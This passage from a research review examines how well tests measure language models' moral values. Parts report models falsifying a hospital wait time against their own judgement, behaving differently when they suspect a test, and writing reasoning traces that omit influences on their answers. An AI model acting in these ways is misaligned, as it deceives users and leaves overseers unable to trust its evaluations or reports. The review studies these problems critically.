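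Pfeffer and colleagues also report their results without the refusals, which raises o1-mini's "yes" rate on the footbridge dilemma from 40% to 60%. Excluding refusals assumes that o1-mini would have said "yes" at the same rate in the runs it refused. If it had answered in every run, the rate could have been anywhere from 40% to 73%. For o3-mini, which refused 88.5% of the time in Himmelreich's repeat, the range is 3% to 92%.

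Himmelreich's other versions show that either "yes" or "no" can replace a refusal. Reversing the order of "Yes" and "No" cut o3's footbridge refusals from 55% to 28% and raised its "no" answers from 40% to 66%. Describing the case cut o3-mini's refusals from 86% to zero, and most of its answers were then "yes".

Another option is to ask again. When ChatGPT or Claude Sonnet declined to answer, *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* used a follow-up prompt with an instruction to choose one of the options. This produces a verdict, but it also changes the elicitation protocol.

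### The same prompt nine days later

Himmelreich collected the answers to the repeated experiment on 5 March and those to the four versions on 14 March. On the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o's "yes" rate fell from 30% to 14% between the two dates, although the model version and settings were the same. The difference is more than four standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The rate was also steady within the first session, at 30.0% to 30.4% in each quarter of the runs.

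Himmelreich suspects that OpenAI changed its safety filters or other software around the model. If so, the deployed product changed while the trained weights stayed the same. With each answer, OpenAI returns a code identifying the configuration that produced it, but Himmelreich did not record these codes and so could not check.

Such drift does not affect every model. When Huang repeated some prompts three days to four weeks later, the average stances of Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna moved by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to +1. Luna gave the same answer to a repeated prompt only 86% of the time, but its average barely moved, so the changed answers look like ordinary variation between runs.

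A difference between two models or two wordings is therefore hard to interpret if researchers tested them on different days. Himmelreich's comparison of the four versions avoids this problem by using only answers from 14 March.

### What is left of the utilitarian turn

Himmelreich's results on the trolley problem are strong evidence against the claim that only reasoning models favour pulling the lever. GPT-4o did so every time when the prompt described the case. A control experiment casts doubt on the answers from GPT-4o mini, which said "yes" to the original prompt in 99% to 100% of runs. When Himmelreich asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?" and offered the answers "Yes, don't pull the lever" and "No, pull the lever", GPT-4o mini chose "yes" 91% of the time, contradicting its other answers. Neither o3-mini nor o3 ever chose "yes" in the control experiment.

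Himmelreich's retest partly supports the footbridge result. When the prompt described the case, the two reasoning models often approved of pushing the man, while the other two never did. But when asked about permissibility, o3 said "yes" only 9% of the time and GPT-4o mini 92% of the time. Himmelreich could not test o1-mini, so the retest does not overturn Pfeffer and colleagues' finding that o1-mini said "yes" more often than GPT-4o to their two prompts.

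Both studies compared different models, which differ in much more than whether they reason. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) instead compared two reasoning settings within each of five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5 397B. The settings were either off and on or minimal and low. Each model answered 100 moral scenarios three times in each setting and labelled each answer with an ethical theory. The majority verdict changed between settings in only 1% to 9% of the scenarios.

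With reasoning, the share of answers that the models labelled utilitarian rose from 43% to 48% for DeepSeek and from 30% to 34% for GPT-5.5, and was essentially stable for the other three. None of these shifts was statistically clear. This is fairly good evidence that reasoning does not cause a large shift toward utilitarianism. Some models reasoned very little (Claude averaged 33 tokens per answer), but Qwen averaged 2,639 and its share was still essentially stable.

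The theory label changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios, more often than the verdict did. However, the label also varied between identical runs in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, so some of that change is probably noise.

### "Should I?" and "Is it permissible?"

Asking whether an act is permissible is different from asking whether one should do it, although Himmelreich describes the rewordings as semantically equivalent. An act is permissible if it is not wrong, and many permissible acts are optional. For example, most people think it is permissible to give a kidney to a stranger, but far fewer would tell a friend that she should. Someone could therefore consistently say that pushing the man is permissible and still answer "no" to "Should I push him?" A strict utilitarian could not, because strict utilitarianism requires us always to do whatever has the best results.

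GPT-4o mini gave this combination of answers on the footbridge dilemma. The answers might reflect a view that pushing is optional, but the model's failure on the reversed trolley question makes a habit of saying "yes" at least as plausible. The main conclusion about GPT-4o and the lever does not depend on this distinction, because the described version used the wording "Should I?" and GPT-4o still answered "yes" every time.

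The distinction also weakens the comparison with people behind the idea of a utilitarian turn. Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015), in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. High scorers tended to regard sacrificing someone for the greater good as optional, but they were not significantly more likely to give strictly utilitarian answers.

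### What the dilemmas measure in people

Suppose a model approved of both sacrifices in every wording. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that such answers are weak evidence of utilitarianism even when people give them. Utilitarianism's core demands are to produce the greatest total well-being in every case and to count everyone's well-being equally. Most people who would push the man reject both. They would put their own children before strangers, and hardly any would kill fifty people to save fifty-one.

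Kahane thinks these people follow ordinary moral rules, which allow exceptions in an emergency if enough is at stake. Many who would not push the man to save five people would probably do it to save a thousand. Those who say "yes" and those who say "no" may therefore share a rule against killing and disagree only about how many lives justify breaking it.

Kahane also reports research on whether people who approve of such sacrifices show more impartial concern for others, such as by being more willing to give money to people in poor countries. The researchers found either no relation or a negative one. Some answers labeled "utilitarian" also did not fit utilitarian theory. One widely used set of dilemmas asked whether it was appropriate to murder an annoying architect, and researchers counted "yes" as the utilitarian answer.

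If Kahane is right, more deliberation would not necessarily make people more utilitarian, because seeing that five is more than one takes no effort. The effort would go into weighing the duty to rescue people against the rule that forbids killing, which a strict utilitarian does not need to do.

Some psychologists disagree. *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good* defends the dilemmas with evidence from philosophers' judgments and a method that estimates concern for outcomes separately from reluctance to cause harm. But Conway, who defends research with such dilemmas, accepts in an exchange with Kahane in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that they do not show whether ordinary people are utilitarians or deontologists. Conway values them as a way to study the processes behind moral judgment.

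The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale uses separate statements to measure two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm means hurting some people to help more, and impartial beneficence means helping everyone equally, even when that takes great personal sacrifice. *Moral Lenses, Political Coordinates* (2026) reprints one of the impartial beneficence statements, that you are morally required to give up your own leg if nothing else will save another person's life.

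In *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025) gave the scale to 15 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now obsolete. They averaged each model's answers over six versions of the instructions, some with the scale reversed, and discarded results that varied too much. Of the 11 models with remaining results on instrumental harm, 9 disagreed with it more strongly than people did. Of the 14 with remaining results on impartial beneficence, 10 agreed with it more strongly than people did, though these were mostly smaller models.

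A committed utilitarian should agree with both the statements about instrumental harm and those about impartial help. Marraffini and colleagues found that the models did not match any standard moral theory. The footbridge dilemma resembles the statements about instrumental harm, so a researcher who used only that dilemma would have missed the models' views on impartial help.

### Three explanations for the same verdicts

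A larger set of verdicts can also fit several principles, as DeepSeek's choices between kidney patients did. Suppose a model says "yes" in three invented cases. Here are three possible explanations:

- **A utilitarian rule:** do whatever produces the most well-being.
- **A deontological rule with exceptions:** do not kill, lie or damage property, unless in an emergency this prevents at least five times as much harm as it causes.
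- **A habit:** answer "yes".

| Question | Model's answer | Utilitarian rule | Rule with exceptions | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should you divert a trolley from five people towards one? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should you lie to a gunman about where ten people are hiding? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should you break a car window to save a baby from the heat? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Should you divert a trolley from 51 people towards 50? | Not yet asked | Yes | No | Yes |
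| In that last case, should you leave the lever alone? | Not yet asked | No | Yes | Yes |

The model's three answers fit all three explanations. The case with 51 and 50 people, adapted from Kahane's example, would distinguish them if researchers asked about it both ways. The utilitarian rule predicts "yes" then "no", the rule with exceptions predicts "no" then "yes", and the habit predicts "yes" twice. Researchers would still need several such cases, since one pair of answers could be noise.

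A language model could realistically have a habit of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna has a similar bias towards affirming the question, although the bias fell from 0.42 to 0.13 when Huang worded the opposite question differently.

Asking the model which theory it followed may not answer the question either. GPT-5.5 labelled its approval of pulling the lever utilitarian, but in Madur's example it also wrote that the one worker "is not being used as a means". That is a standard deontological reason for treating the lever differently from the footbridge, and it makes no difference to a strict utilitarian.

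GPT-4o's answers to the described dilemmas are more informative, because it always approved of pulling the lever and never of pushing the man. This rules out both a habit of saying "yes" and the simple utilitarian rule. A more elaborate utilitarianism could still fit if it counted the harm that might result from a chatbot telling users to push people off bridges.

The doctrine of double effect also fits, since the man's death is the means of stopping the trolley and the worker's death is a side effect. A plain ban on using physical force against people fits as well, and GPT-4o may just have learned the usual answers to two famous cases. A less familiar case could help separate the doctrine from the ban. Suppose an engineer can shut off a gas leak and save five people only by barging past a colleague on a narrow walkway, and the colleague will fall to his death. His death would be a side effect,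 so the doctrine could permit the act, but the ban would not.

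## Do the apparent values hold across tests and in action?

Someone who applies the doctrine of double effect to trolleys and gas leaks should also use it to judge a doctor who gives a dying patient painkillers that may shorten her life. Any moral framework should carry over like this to new cases, to other tests of the same value, and to conduct. If a principle of honesty leads a model to put honesty before kindness on a questionnaire, the model should also object more to a large lie than to a small one, rank honesty highly on a different questionnaire, and refuse to falsify figures when it does a company's accounts.

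If the preference for honesty shows up only on the first questionnaire, it is probably not a principle. But the other tests may have measured something else, or another consideration may have outweighed honesty in practice, so it matters why the preference didn't show up elsewhere.

### Better and worse versions of an outcome

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether models' preferences carry over to better and worse versions of the same outcome. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each. An invented example might range from a town whose tap water makes people ill to one with the cleanest water in the country. After checks by people and GPT-5.5, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. Most are about politics, economics or personal finances, so they test preferences in general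 more than moral views.

They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives and asked each question 20 times, ten times in each order. If a model prefers safe tap water to a new stadium, it should not prefer the stadium to even better water. The rate at which it chooses the water should therefore never fall from one step to the next:

p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p₇.

The rates 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% pass this test. If the fifth rate were 48%, they would fail, because the model would choose the water at step five less often than the worse water at step four. Each model produced 3,000 such curves, one for each combination of ladder and alternative. The table shows the share of curves that never fell and the share with a statistically clear trend.

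| Model | Never falls, no reasoning | Never falls, with reasoning | Clear trend, no reasoning | Clear trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

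Reasoning greatly improved the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models, made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron 3 Super, and lowered GLM-4.5's score. GPT-5.4 Mini beat the full-sized GPT-5.4 in both settings, so larger models did not always do better. Ajayi and colleagues say a coherent model would pass nearly 100% of the time, and they conclude that earlier research overstated how coherent models' preferences are.

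### Could a coherent but noisy chooser fail?

A coherent model would pass nearly every time only if its answers contained almost no noise. Suppose a model's true rate of choosing the water rises evenly from 20% at step one to 80% at step seven. Its preferences are perfectly ordered, but researchers see only 20 answers at each step. The observed rate will fall by chance about one time in five between a step with a true rate of 50% and the next, with a true rate of 60%. To pass, the model must get through six such comparisons without a fall. The table gives the chances of passing for this model and two other imaginary ones, assuming all answers are independent.

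| True rates at steps 1 to 7 | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% | 19% |
| 2%, 10%, 30%, 50%, 70%, 90%, 98% | 71% |
| 50% at every step, because the model always picks the first option | 100% |

The rule can therefore fail a coherent chooser most of the time and pass a model that ignores the content. Most pass rates for real models lie between those of the two coherent choosers.

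Flat curves also help explain why reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models but reduced the share of curves with a clear trend for all six. With reasoning, at least 22% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves passed without a clear trend. A flat curve is little evidence that the model values better versions more, though it is not necessarily a fault, since a model may reasonably prefer an end to world hunger to any version of a new car.

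Chance probably does not explain most of the failures, though. The models ran at temperature 0, so 20 answers to one question varied much less than 20 independent draws would. Ajayi and colleagues report that the rates were usually close to 0% or 100%, which leaves little room for variation between runs.

A different kind of noise could still be responsible. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, describe models' choices with a random utility model, a standard tool in economics. It treats the appeal of an option as

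appeal = predictable preference + error,

where the error covers anything peculiar to the particular case. A model might react badly to one phrase at step five every time it reads it. Its preferences could be orderly on average, and it would still fail at that step in every run. Researchers could check this by writing each step in several ways and averaging the results.

Ajayi and colleagues argue that noise doesn't explain the results, because it would affect all subjects equally and the models did much worse on religion and personal freedom than on saving lives. But noise matters most when two options are close in value, so it could affect some subjects more than others. The comparison also rests on one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

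The study does show that the models' preferences partly carry over. When the models chose between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time on average. For about 95% of the ladders, knowing the step also helped to predict choices that the researchers had set aside. The failures are evidence against an exact ranking of outcomes, but they don't rule out a looser tendency to prefer better ones.

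### From general principles to concrete cases

A model can also give inconsistent answers on two tests of the same moral values. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* summarises an early experiment by Nunes and colleagues (2024) on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long since replaced. They gave both models the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how far they endorse general values such as care, fairness and respect for authority. They compared the answers with the models' judgements of short stories in which someone violates one of these values.

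The two models answered each test about as consistently as people do. But their general values accounted for only 1% to 10% of the variation in their judgements of the stories, compared with 17% to 38% for people. A person who says that fairness matters a great deal is likely to judge a cheat somewhat more harshly than others do, but the models' general answers were almost no help in predicting how they would judge a story.

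However, the comparison with people may be unfair. The human figures come from many people with different values. With only two models, the variation in their scores presumably came from repeated runs of the same model. If a model's values are stable, the differences between its runs are mostly noise, and noise on one test will not predict noise on the other. We would then expect a low correlation whether or not the model applies its general values to the stories.

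Jung and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing 17 models with one another, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used the same moral questionnaire and two others, on sexism and racism. Reliability was moderate. When they reworded the questions, most models changed their answers no more often than 150 people did. Reversing the order of the answer options changed the models' answers much more, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire.

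They then compared the scores with what the models did in more realistic tasks. For morality, they asked the models for advice on dilemmas such as "Should I report my colleague's underperformance to my manager?", and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the value being tested. A model with a high score for authority, for example, should have been more likely to advise against defying a boss. For sexism and racism, they asked the models to write reference letters and recommend neighbourhoods to people moving house.

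Questionnaire scores did not predict the models' behaviour. The correlations were weak or negative for all three subjects, and some models with low sexism or racism scores behaved worse than higher-scoring models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism, but in its letters for women it emphasised warmth and generosity, which can hurt a candidate's chances.

The sample is small for a conclusion about correlations. The researchers had to exclude one model from the tasks, and with 16 models, a correlation has to be about 0.5 before it clearly differs from zero, so they could easily have missed a moderate link between moral scores and advice. The questionnaires correlated with one another as psychological theory predicts, but those correlations were also below 0.5, so this more favourable result is uncertain too. Still, anyone who uses a questionnaire score to predict a model's advice needs evidence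 that the two are linked, and this study found none.

### Recognising what a question measures

A model might score well on a questionnaire because it is obvious what the questions measure. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is clearly about being forgiving, and developers train models to sound agreeable. It isn't obvious what is being measured when a user asks whether to invite his girlfriend to his weekly cinema trip with a friend.

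*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested this explanation on eight open-source models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. The study used two questionnaires about Schwartz's ten values, two about personality, and 104 real questions from users and advice columns, each with five ready-made replies. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing tradition, for instance, if people who valued tradition tended to identify with it.

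The researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to the existing replies, rather than asking it to write its own, and averaged the results for each value or trait. This gave every model a second profile based on what it was likely to write.

The questionnaires agreed more closely with one another than with the model's replies. The two value questionnaires gave similar rankings of a model's values, with an average correlation of 0.74, and the correlation between the two personality questionnaires was 0.77. The correlations between questionnaires and replies were only 0.28 and 0.31 for values, and 0.11 and 0.26 for personality.

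Models could also identify what a questionnaire item measured. When the researchers asked whether an item was about a certain value or trait, the models' average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.69 and 0.83. For the user questions and replies, it was 0.09. This contrast is somewhat exaggerated because the researchers assigned values to replies based on people's ratings. A reply may contain no visible sign of its assigned value, so a careful human reader might also have done badly.

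A rewriting experiment is better evidence that recognition matters. Song and colleagues reworded questionnaire items to make them less obvious without changing what they were meant to measure. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". After the rewording, the trait behind an item accounted for 24% of the variation in the models' answers to the personality items, down from 49%. For the value items, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

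Recognition explains part of the models' consistency on questionnaires, especially about personality. Much of the consistency on values remained, however, and could come from stable preferences or from hints that the rewriting missed. The missing link between the two profiles also counts less against the models than it seems to, because even among people, the value assigned to a reply accounted for only 8% of the variation in how closely they identified with it. That was still clearly above the 2% expected by chance, whereas the models' figures were no better than chance.

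The problem probably affects moral questionnaires too. A statement such as "It can never be right to kill a human being" has an obvious subject, and a model can give the approved answer without applying the principle anywhere else. This problem differs from the response bias that Meyer and colleagues measured because the model responds to the content of the question, so balancing forward and reverse items would not remove it.

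### Do preferences predict what a model does?

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute asked five unnamed leading models to choose between 72 possible recipients of donations. In separate conversations, a user asked the models which of two recipients to give money to. The models' preferences and their advice ranked the recipients almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the researchers did not steer the models towards answering, the models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked lower.

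The same preferences had little effect on the quality of the models' work. The researchers told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a certain recipient. Two of the five models were more accurate when they liked the recipient, but by less than one percentage point, and another tended to be less accurate. On harder tasks that involved tools, the researchers found no effect, though they had too few runs to detect a small one.

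*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested the same idea with writing tasks. Zhou and Ackerman first confirmed that seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, had orderly preferences. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the work won a competition. The outcome was either high or low in that model's ranking. Three other models, which were not told the outcome, judged which piece was better.

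| Comparison | How often the first won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs. less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Request for extra effort vs. no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome mentioned | 40.5% |

The last three rows show that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges could notice. The sponsor also affected quality, since the models wrote worse when the money would fund something harmful. These results make the first row fairly strong evidence that the preferences did not motivate these models to work harder.

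It is much weaker evidence that the preferences are not values. A surgeon may think cancer research more important than opera and still operate equally well on a cancer researcher and an opera singer. In three of the four subject areas, both outcomes involved saving lives, so even the less preferred one gave the model a reason to do well. Developers also train models to do good work for every user, and that training could easily outweigh a mild preference about where the prize money goes.

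The two studies are therefore compatible. A question about where to donate closely resembles the question used to measure the preference, so the answers unsurprisingly agree. To improve an essay, the preference would have to affect something quite different. The first result supports a disposition to favour certain recipients, but a broader value would need to show up in tasks less like the original test.

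In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks or questions and then start on the one they picked. All 20 tended to avoid questions that required an ethical judgement and questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that a model would pick a question with an unwelcome honest answer over an otherwise similar one only about 14% of the time. A questionnaire about honesty could easily miss this tendency, because a model can endorse honesty and answer truthfully when it has to, yet still avoid these questions when it has a choice.

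Questions about specific intentions may predict behaviour better than questions about general traits. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of question on 11 models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Maverick. For example, they might ask a model whether it intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular game, or whether it was cautious in general. The models then did tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty about their own confidence, giving in to others' opinions, and implicit bias.

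When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, intentions and related attitudes had an average correlation of 0.40 with behaviour on the first three tasks. General personality traits had correlations of 0.06 to 0.07. The combined correlation varied widely between models, from 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −0.53 for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In one conversation, however, the model can read its earlier answers and match them. When Kocielnik and colleagues used separate conversations, the link disappeared for giving in to others' opinions but remained for honesty and implicit bias. A stated intention can therefore be evidence of a disposition in one area but not in another.

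Economic decisions give a similarly mixed picture. Yamin and colleagues asked models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, to diagnose patients, and inferred from the diagnoses how heavily each model weighed a missed illness against a false alarm. The models' decisions were fairly consistent, but their descriptions of their own trade-offs were inaccurate. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences measured with direct questions to predict moves in economic games. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself. The size of the errors about the partner's winnings or the environment depended on the game and the model.

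### Acting against its own judgement

Unlike these studies, *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether a model does what it considers right. It used 248 scenarios in which breaking a moral rule brings some advantage. In one, Dana works at a hospital where emergency patients waited 38 minutes on average. The hospital will receive a bonus if it reports an average under 30, and the bonus pays for three jobs, including Dana's. Reblitz-Richardson asked the model which option Dana should choose and, in a separate conversation, told the model that it was Dana and asked it to act.

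OLMo-3-7B, a small open-source model, consistently judged that Dana should report 38 minutes. When it was put in Dana's place, it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed a screening based on the model's own actions, about one time in five it did what it had judged to be wrong. Because of this screening, the rate is not an estimate for moral choices in general. The gap was smaller when Reblitz-Richardson removed the bonus and similar pressures from the stories, so the temptation contributed to the gap.

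Part of the gap between the model's judgement and its choices may reflect how it had to answer. It could reason in writing before it judged Dana, but it had to choose its action by giving a single letter. When it could think about the stakes before acting, its choices moved closer to its judgement.

The gap also depended on training. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed it, but Tulu 3, which another developer trained from the same starting weights, did not. Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-OSS-20B (run without reasoning) did not show it either. All five models are small, so the results may not hold for the best current ones, but they do show that a gap between judgement and action is not inevitable in a language model.

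Closing the gap is not always an improvement. In another set of scenarios, reasoning moved OLMo-3 and GPT-OSS-20B towards obeying a written approval rule even though doing so would harm someone who was not present. Respect for stated rules fits both this result and the earlier ones better than concern for people, which should have moved the models away from obeying the rule here.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on models that act for users, concludes that the gap between moral judgement and behaviour widens sharply when models work as agents. Much of its evidence comes from stress tests that give the model conflicting goals, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

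### The same gap in people

People also fail to act on their values. Reblitz-Richardson notes that the relation between moral judgement and moral action has been a central problem in moral psychology since Augusto Blasi's 1980 review. Kocielnik and colleagues cite research showing that people's intentions to do a specific thing correlate at about 0.47 with what they do, while broad personality traits rarely correlate above 0.20 with a specific action.

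These correlations leave a lot of room for inconsistency. If intentions and behaviour both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.47 means that someone with an above-average intention has about a 66% chance of above-average behaviour. With a correlation of 0.20, the chance is 56%, close to the 50% expected if the two were unrelated. Finding no link between a model's broad traits and its behaviour on one narrow task is therefore weak evidence that models differ from people.

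A lapse, like an inconsistent verdict, does not show that a person or a model has no values. OLMo-3 gave in to temptation in the role of Dana, and an honest accountant might do the same to save her job. But we usually have other evidence of a person's honesty. Questionnaires also predict something about people's answers in realistic situations, as the human ratings in Song and colleagues' study confirm. For many models, the questionnaire or forced choice is the only evidence of the value. If that evidence does not predict the model's advice or actions, there is little reason to think the model holds the value but sometimes fails to live up to it.

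### When a model suspects a test

A model's values may carry over from one test to another but not to ordinary use, because the model may detect that both are tests and respond to them differently. Wang and colleagues note that recent models often detect when researchers are testing them.

Suppose a model gives honest advice at rate t when it suspects a test and at rate u when it does not. If it has this suspicion in a share s of conversations, the overall rate is

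rate = s × t + (1 − s) × u.

Suppose a model gives honest advice 95% of the time when it suspects a test (t) and 70% of the time when it doesn't (u). If it suspects a test in 90% of the researchers' conversations but only 10% of ordinary ones, the researchers will measure a rate of 92.5%, while users will get honest advice 72.5% of the time. Repeating the test would only estimate the 92.5% more precisely. A second test that the model recognised equally often would seem to confirm the first.

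Suspecting a test may not change what a model does, in which case t and u are equal and it doesn't matter how often the model is suspicious. But if the model is suspicious in nearly all their tests, researchers have little direct evidence about u, so they can't assume that the two rates are equal.

Some tests are more vulnerable to this than others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have recognised the experiment, but argue that this matters less because it is far from obvious which of two ordinary tasks is the "right" choice. In many moral tests, the expected answer is easier to guess. A model that recognises Dana's story as a test can easily guess that it should report 38 minutes, and a story about a runaway trolley is easy to recognise as a test. Researchers could reduce the problem by using requests from real users and leaving the moral issue as inconspicuous as it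 was in the original conversation.

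## Do written reasons or internal states show how a verdict was reached?

Even a test that no model could recognise would record only what the model answers. To find out how it reached an answer, researchers can read the reasons it writes or examine its internal states while it runs. Many current models write a reasoning trace, a text in which they work through a question before giving the final answer.

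Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to evict a tenant who is three months behind with the rent. The trace mentions the tenant's illness and the landlord's mortgage, and the final answer is that eviction would be wrong. The trace could be related to this verdict in three ways:

- It could be a cause of the verdict. A model generates each token from all the text before it, so the answer can depend on the trace. If the trace had not mentioned the illness, the answer might have been different.
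- It could be a partial record. The illness mattered, but so did something that the trace leaves out, such as the landlord's remark that his wife thinks eviction would be cruel.
- It could be a justification composed for the verdict. The model was bound to answer "wrong" as soon as it had read the question, and the trace only supplies suitable reasons.

A reasoning trace can cause a verdict and still leave out part of what influenced the verdict. An explanation that a model writes after its verdict cannot have caused it, but may describe the cause correctly.

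Researchers can edit or remove the trace to see whether the verdict depends on it. They can also add a biasing hint to the prompt and check whether the trace mentions the hint. These experiments test different aspects of faithfulness, which is how closely the stated reasons match what produced the answer. A trace can do well on one test and badly on the other.

### Editing and removing the trace

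For 30 moral dilemmas, *MoReBench* collected traces in which human experts argued for each of the two possible actions, then substituted them for the traces of three models, including GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek R1. The models changed their original choice 81% to 92% of the time when the new trace argued against it, but only 1% to 10% of the time when the trace agreed with it, so the unfamiliar writing does not explain the changes. The paper concludes that traces are probably faithful in moral settings.

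The experiment shows that these models' verdicts depend on the trace they are given, but not that the reasons in a model's own trace produced its verdict. A model could lean towards "wrong" on reading the landlord's question, write a trace that supports that answer, and then take its verdict from the trace. Replacing the trace would change that model's verdict too.

Removing the trace helps test this possibility. Madur roughly did this by comparing higher and lower reasoning settings, and the verdict rarely changed. Both results make sense if a trace can determine the verdict but usually leads to the one the model would have given anyway. However, the two studies used different models and cases, and some of Madur's models still reasoned a little in the lower setting. OLMo-3's choices depended more on whether it could reason first.

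*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which researchers cut short Claude models' written reasoning, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. The models' answers depended on this reasoning much more in some tasks than in others, so results from mathematics or science may not carry over to moral questions.

A model's trace can also reach one answer while the model gives another. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that this could happen when models were pressed with replies such as "Are you sure?" The questions were multiple-choice and not specifically moral, but if the same happens when a user disputes a moral verdict, the trace would mislead readers about the model's final answer.

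### Planting a hint

Young tested whether traces mention a known influence on the answer. Young gave 12 open-source reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, with and without hints that pointed to a certain answer, such as a suggestion from the user. Young then checked whether the trace acknowledged the hint in the 10,276 cases where it had changed the answer.

The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% for Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and it also depended on the type of hint. An earlier study that Young cites found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, so at least some newer models acknowledge hints much more often. In another study, which used logic puzzles, DeepSeek R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

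These percentages depend on how the traces are classified. Three methods applied to the same traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and for hints from the user, two of the methods agreed hardly more often than chance would predict. Young also found by keyword search that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers, and concludes that models recognise the influence but suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are usually short and leave out most of the trace.

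None of these questions were moral dilemmas. The closest moral evidence comes from Blandfort and colleagues, who found that short cues shifted models' decisions about which group of patients to save. Some cues backfired, pushing the choice in the opposite direction. In the traces from these cases, the models typically discussed fairness, discrimination or bias, and the researchers interpret many of these traces as principled resistance to the cue.

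This is plausible, but a model may have learned to write about discrimination whenever a question mentions nationality or gender, whether or not writing about it affects its choice. Deleting those passages from the trace would test the interpretation. If it is right, the backfire should weaken. Blandfort and colleagues use the traces to help explain the shifts, not as their main evidence.

There is fairly good evidence that a model's reasoning traces on moral questions can affect its verdicts, but little evidence on how complete those traces are. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* warns that studies that grade the maturity of a model's moral explanations may not be measuring its reasoning.

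### Reasons before and after the verdict

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway and colleagues compared the reasons that models gave before and after a decision, using 640 scenarios similar to those in the Moral Machine experiment. They told the models either to reason and then decide, or to decide and then explain. The models included GPT-4.1, Gemma 3 27B and DeepSeek V3, all since replaced.

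Another model labelled each text with one or more of 16 reasons. Eight counted as consequentialist, meaning that they concern results, such as saving the most lives. The other eight counted as deontological, such as treating everyone equally or protecting the vulnerable. The researchers then calculated

gap = share of consequentialist reasons − share of deontological reasons.

The average gap was 0.052 when the reasons came before the decision and 0.230 when they came after it. This means that about 53% of the reasons given before the decision were consequentialist, compared with 62% of those given after it. The earlier reasons were more deontological than the later ones, but on average they still leaned slightly towards consequences.

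MINT Lab's review, *Language Model Moral Competence*, says this suggests that models have no stable ethical framework and adapt their justifications to the task. The result doesn't establish that, because the study didn't compare two explanations of the same verdicts. Whether the models reasoned or decided first also changed their decisions. On a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group, they scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first.

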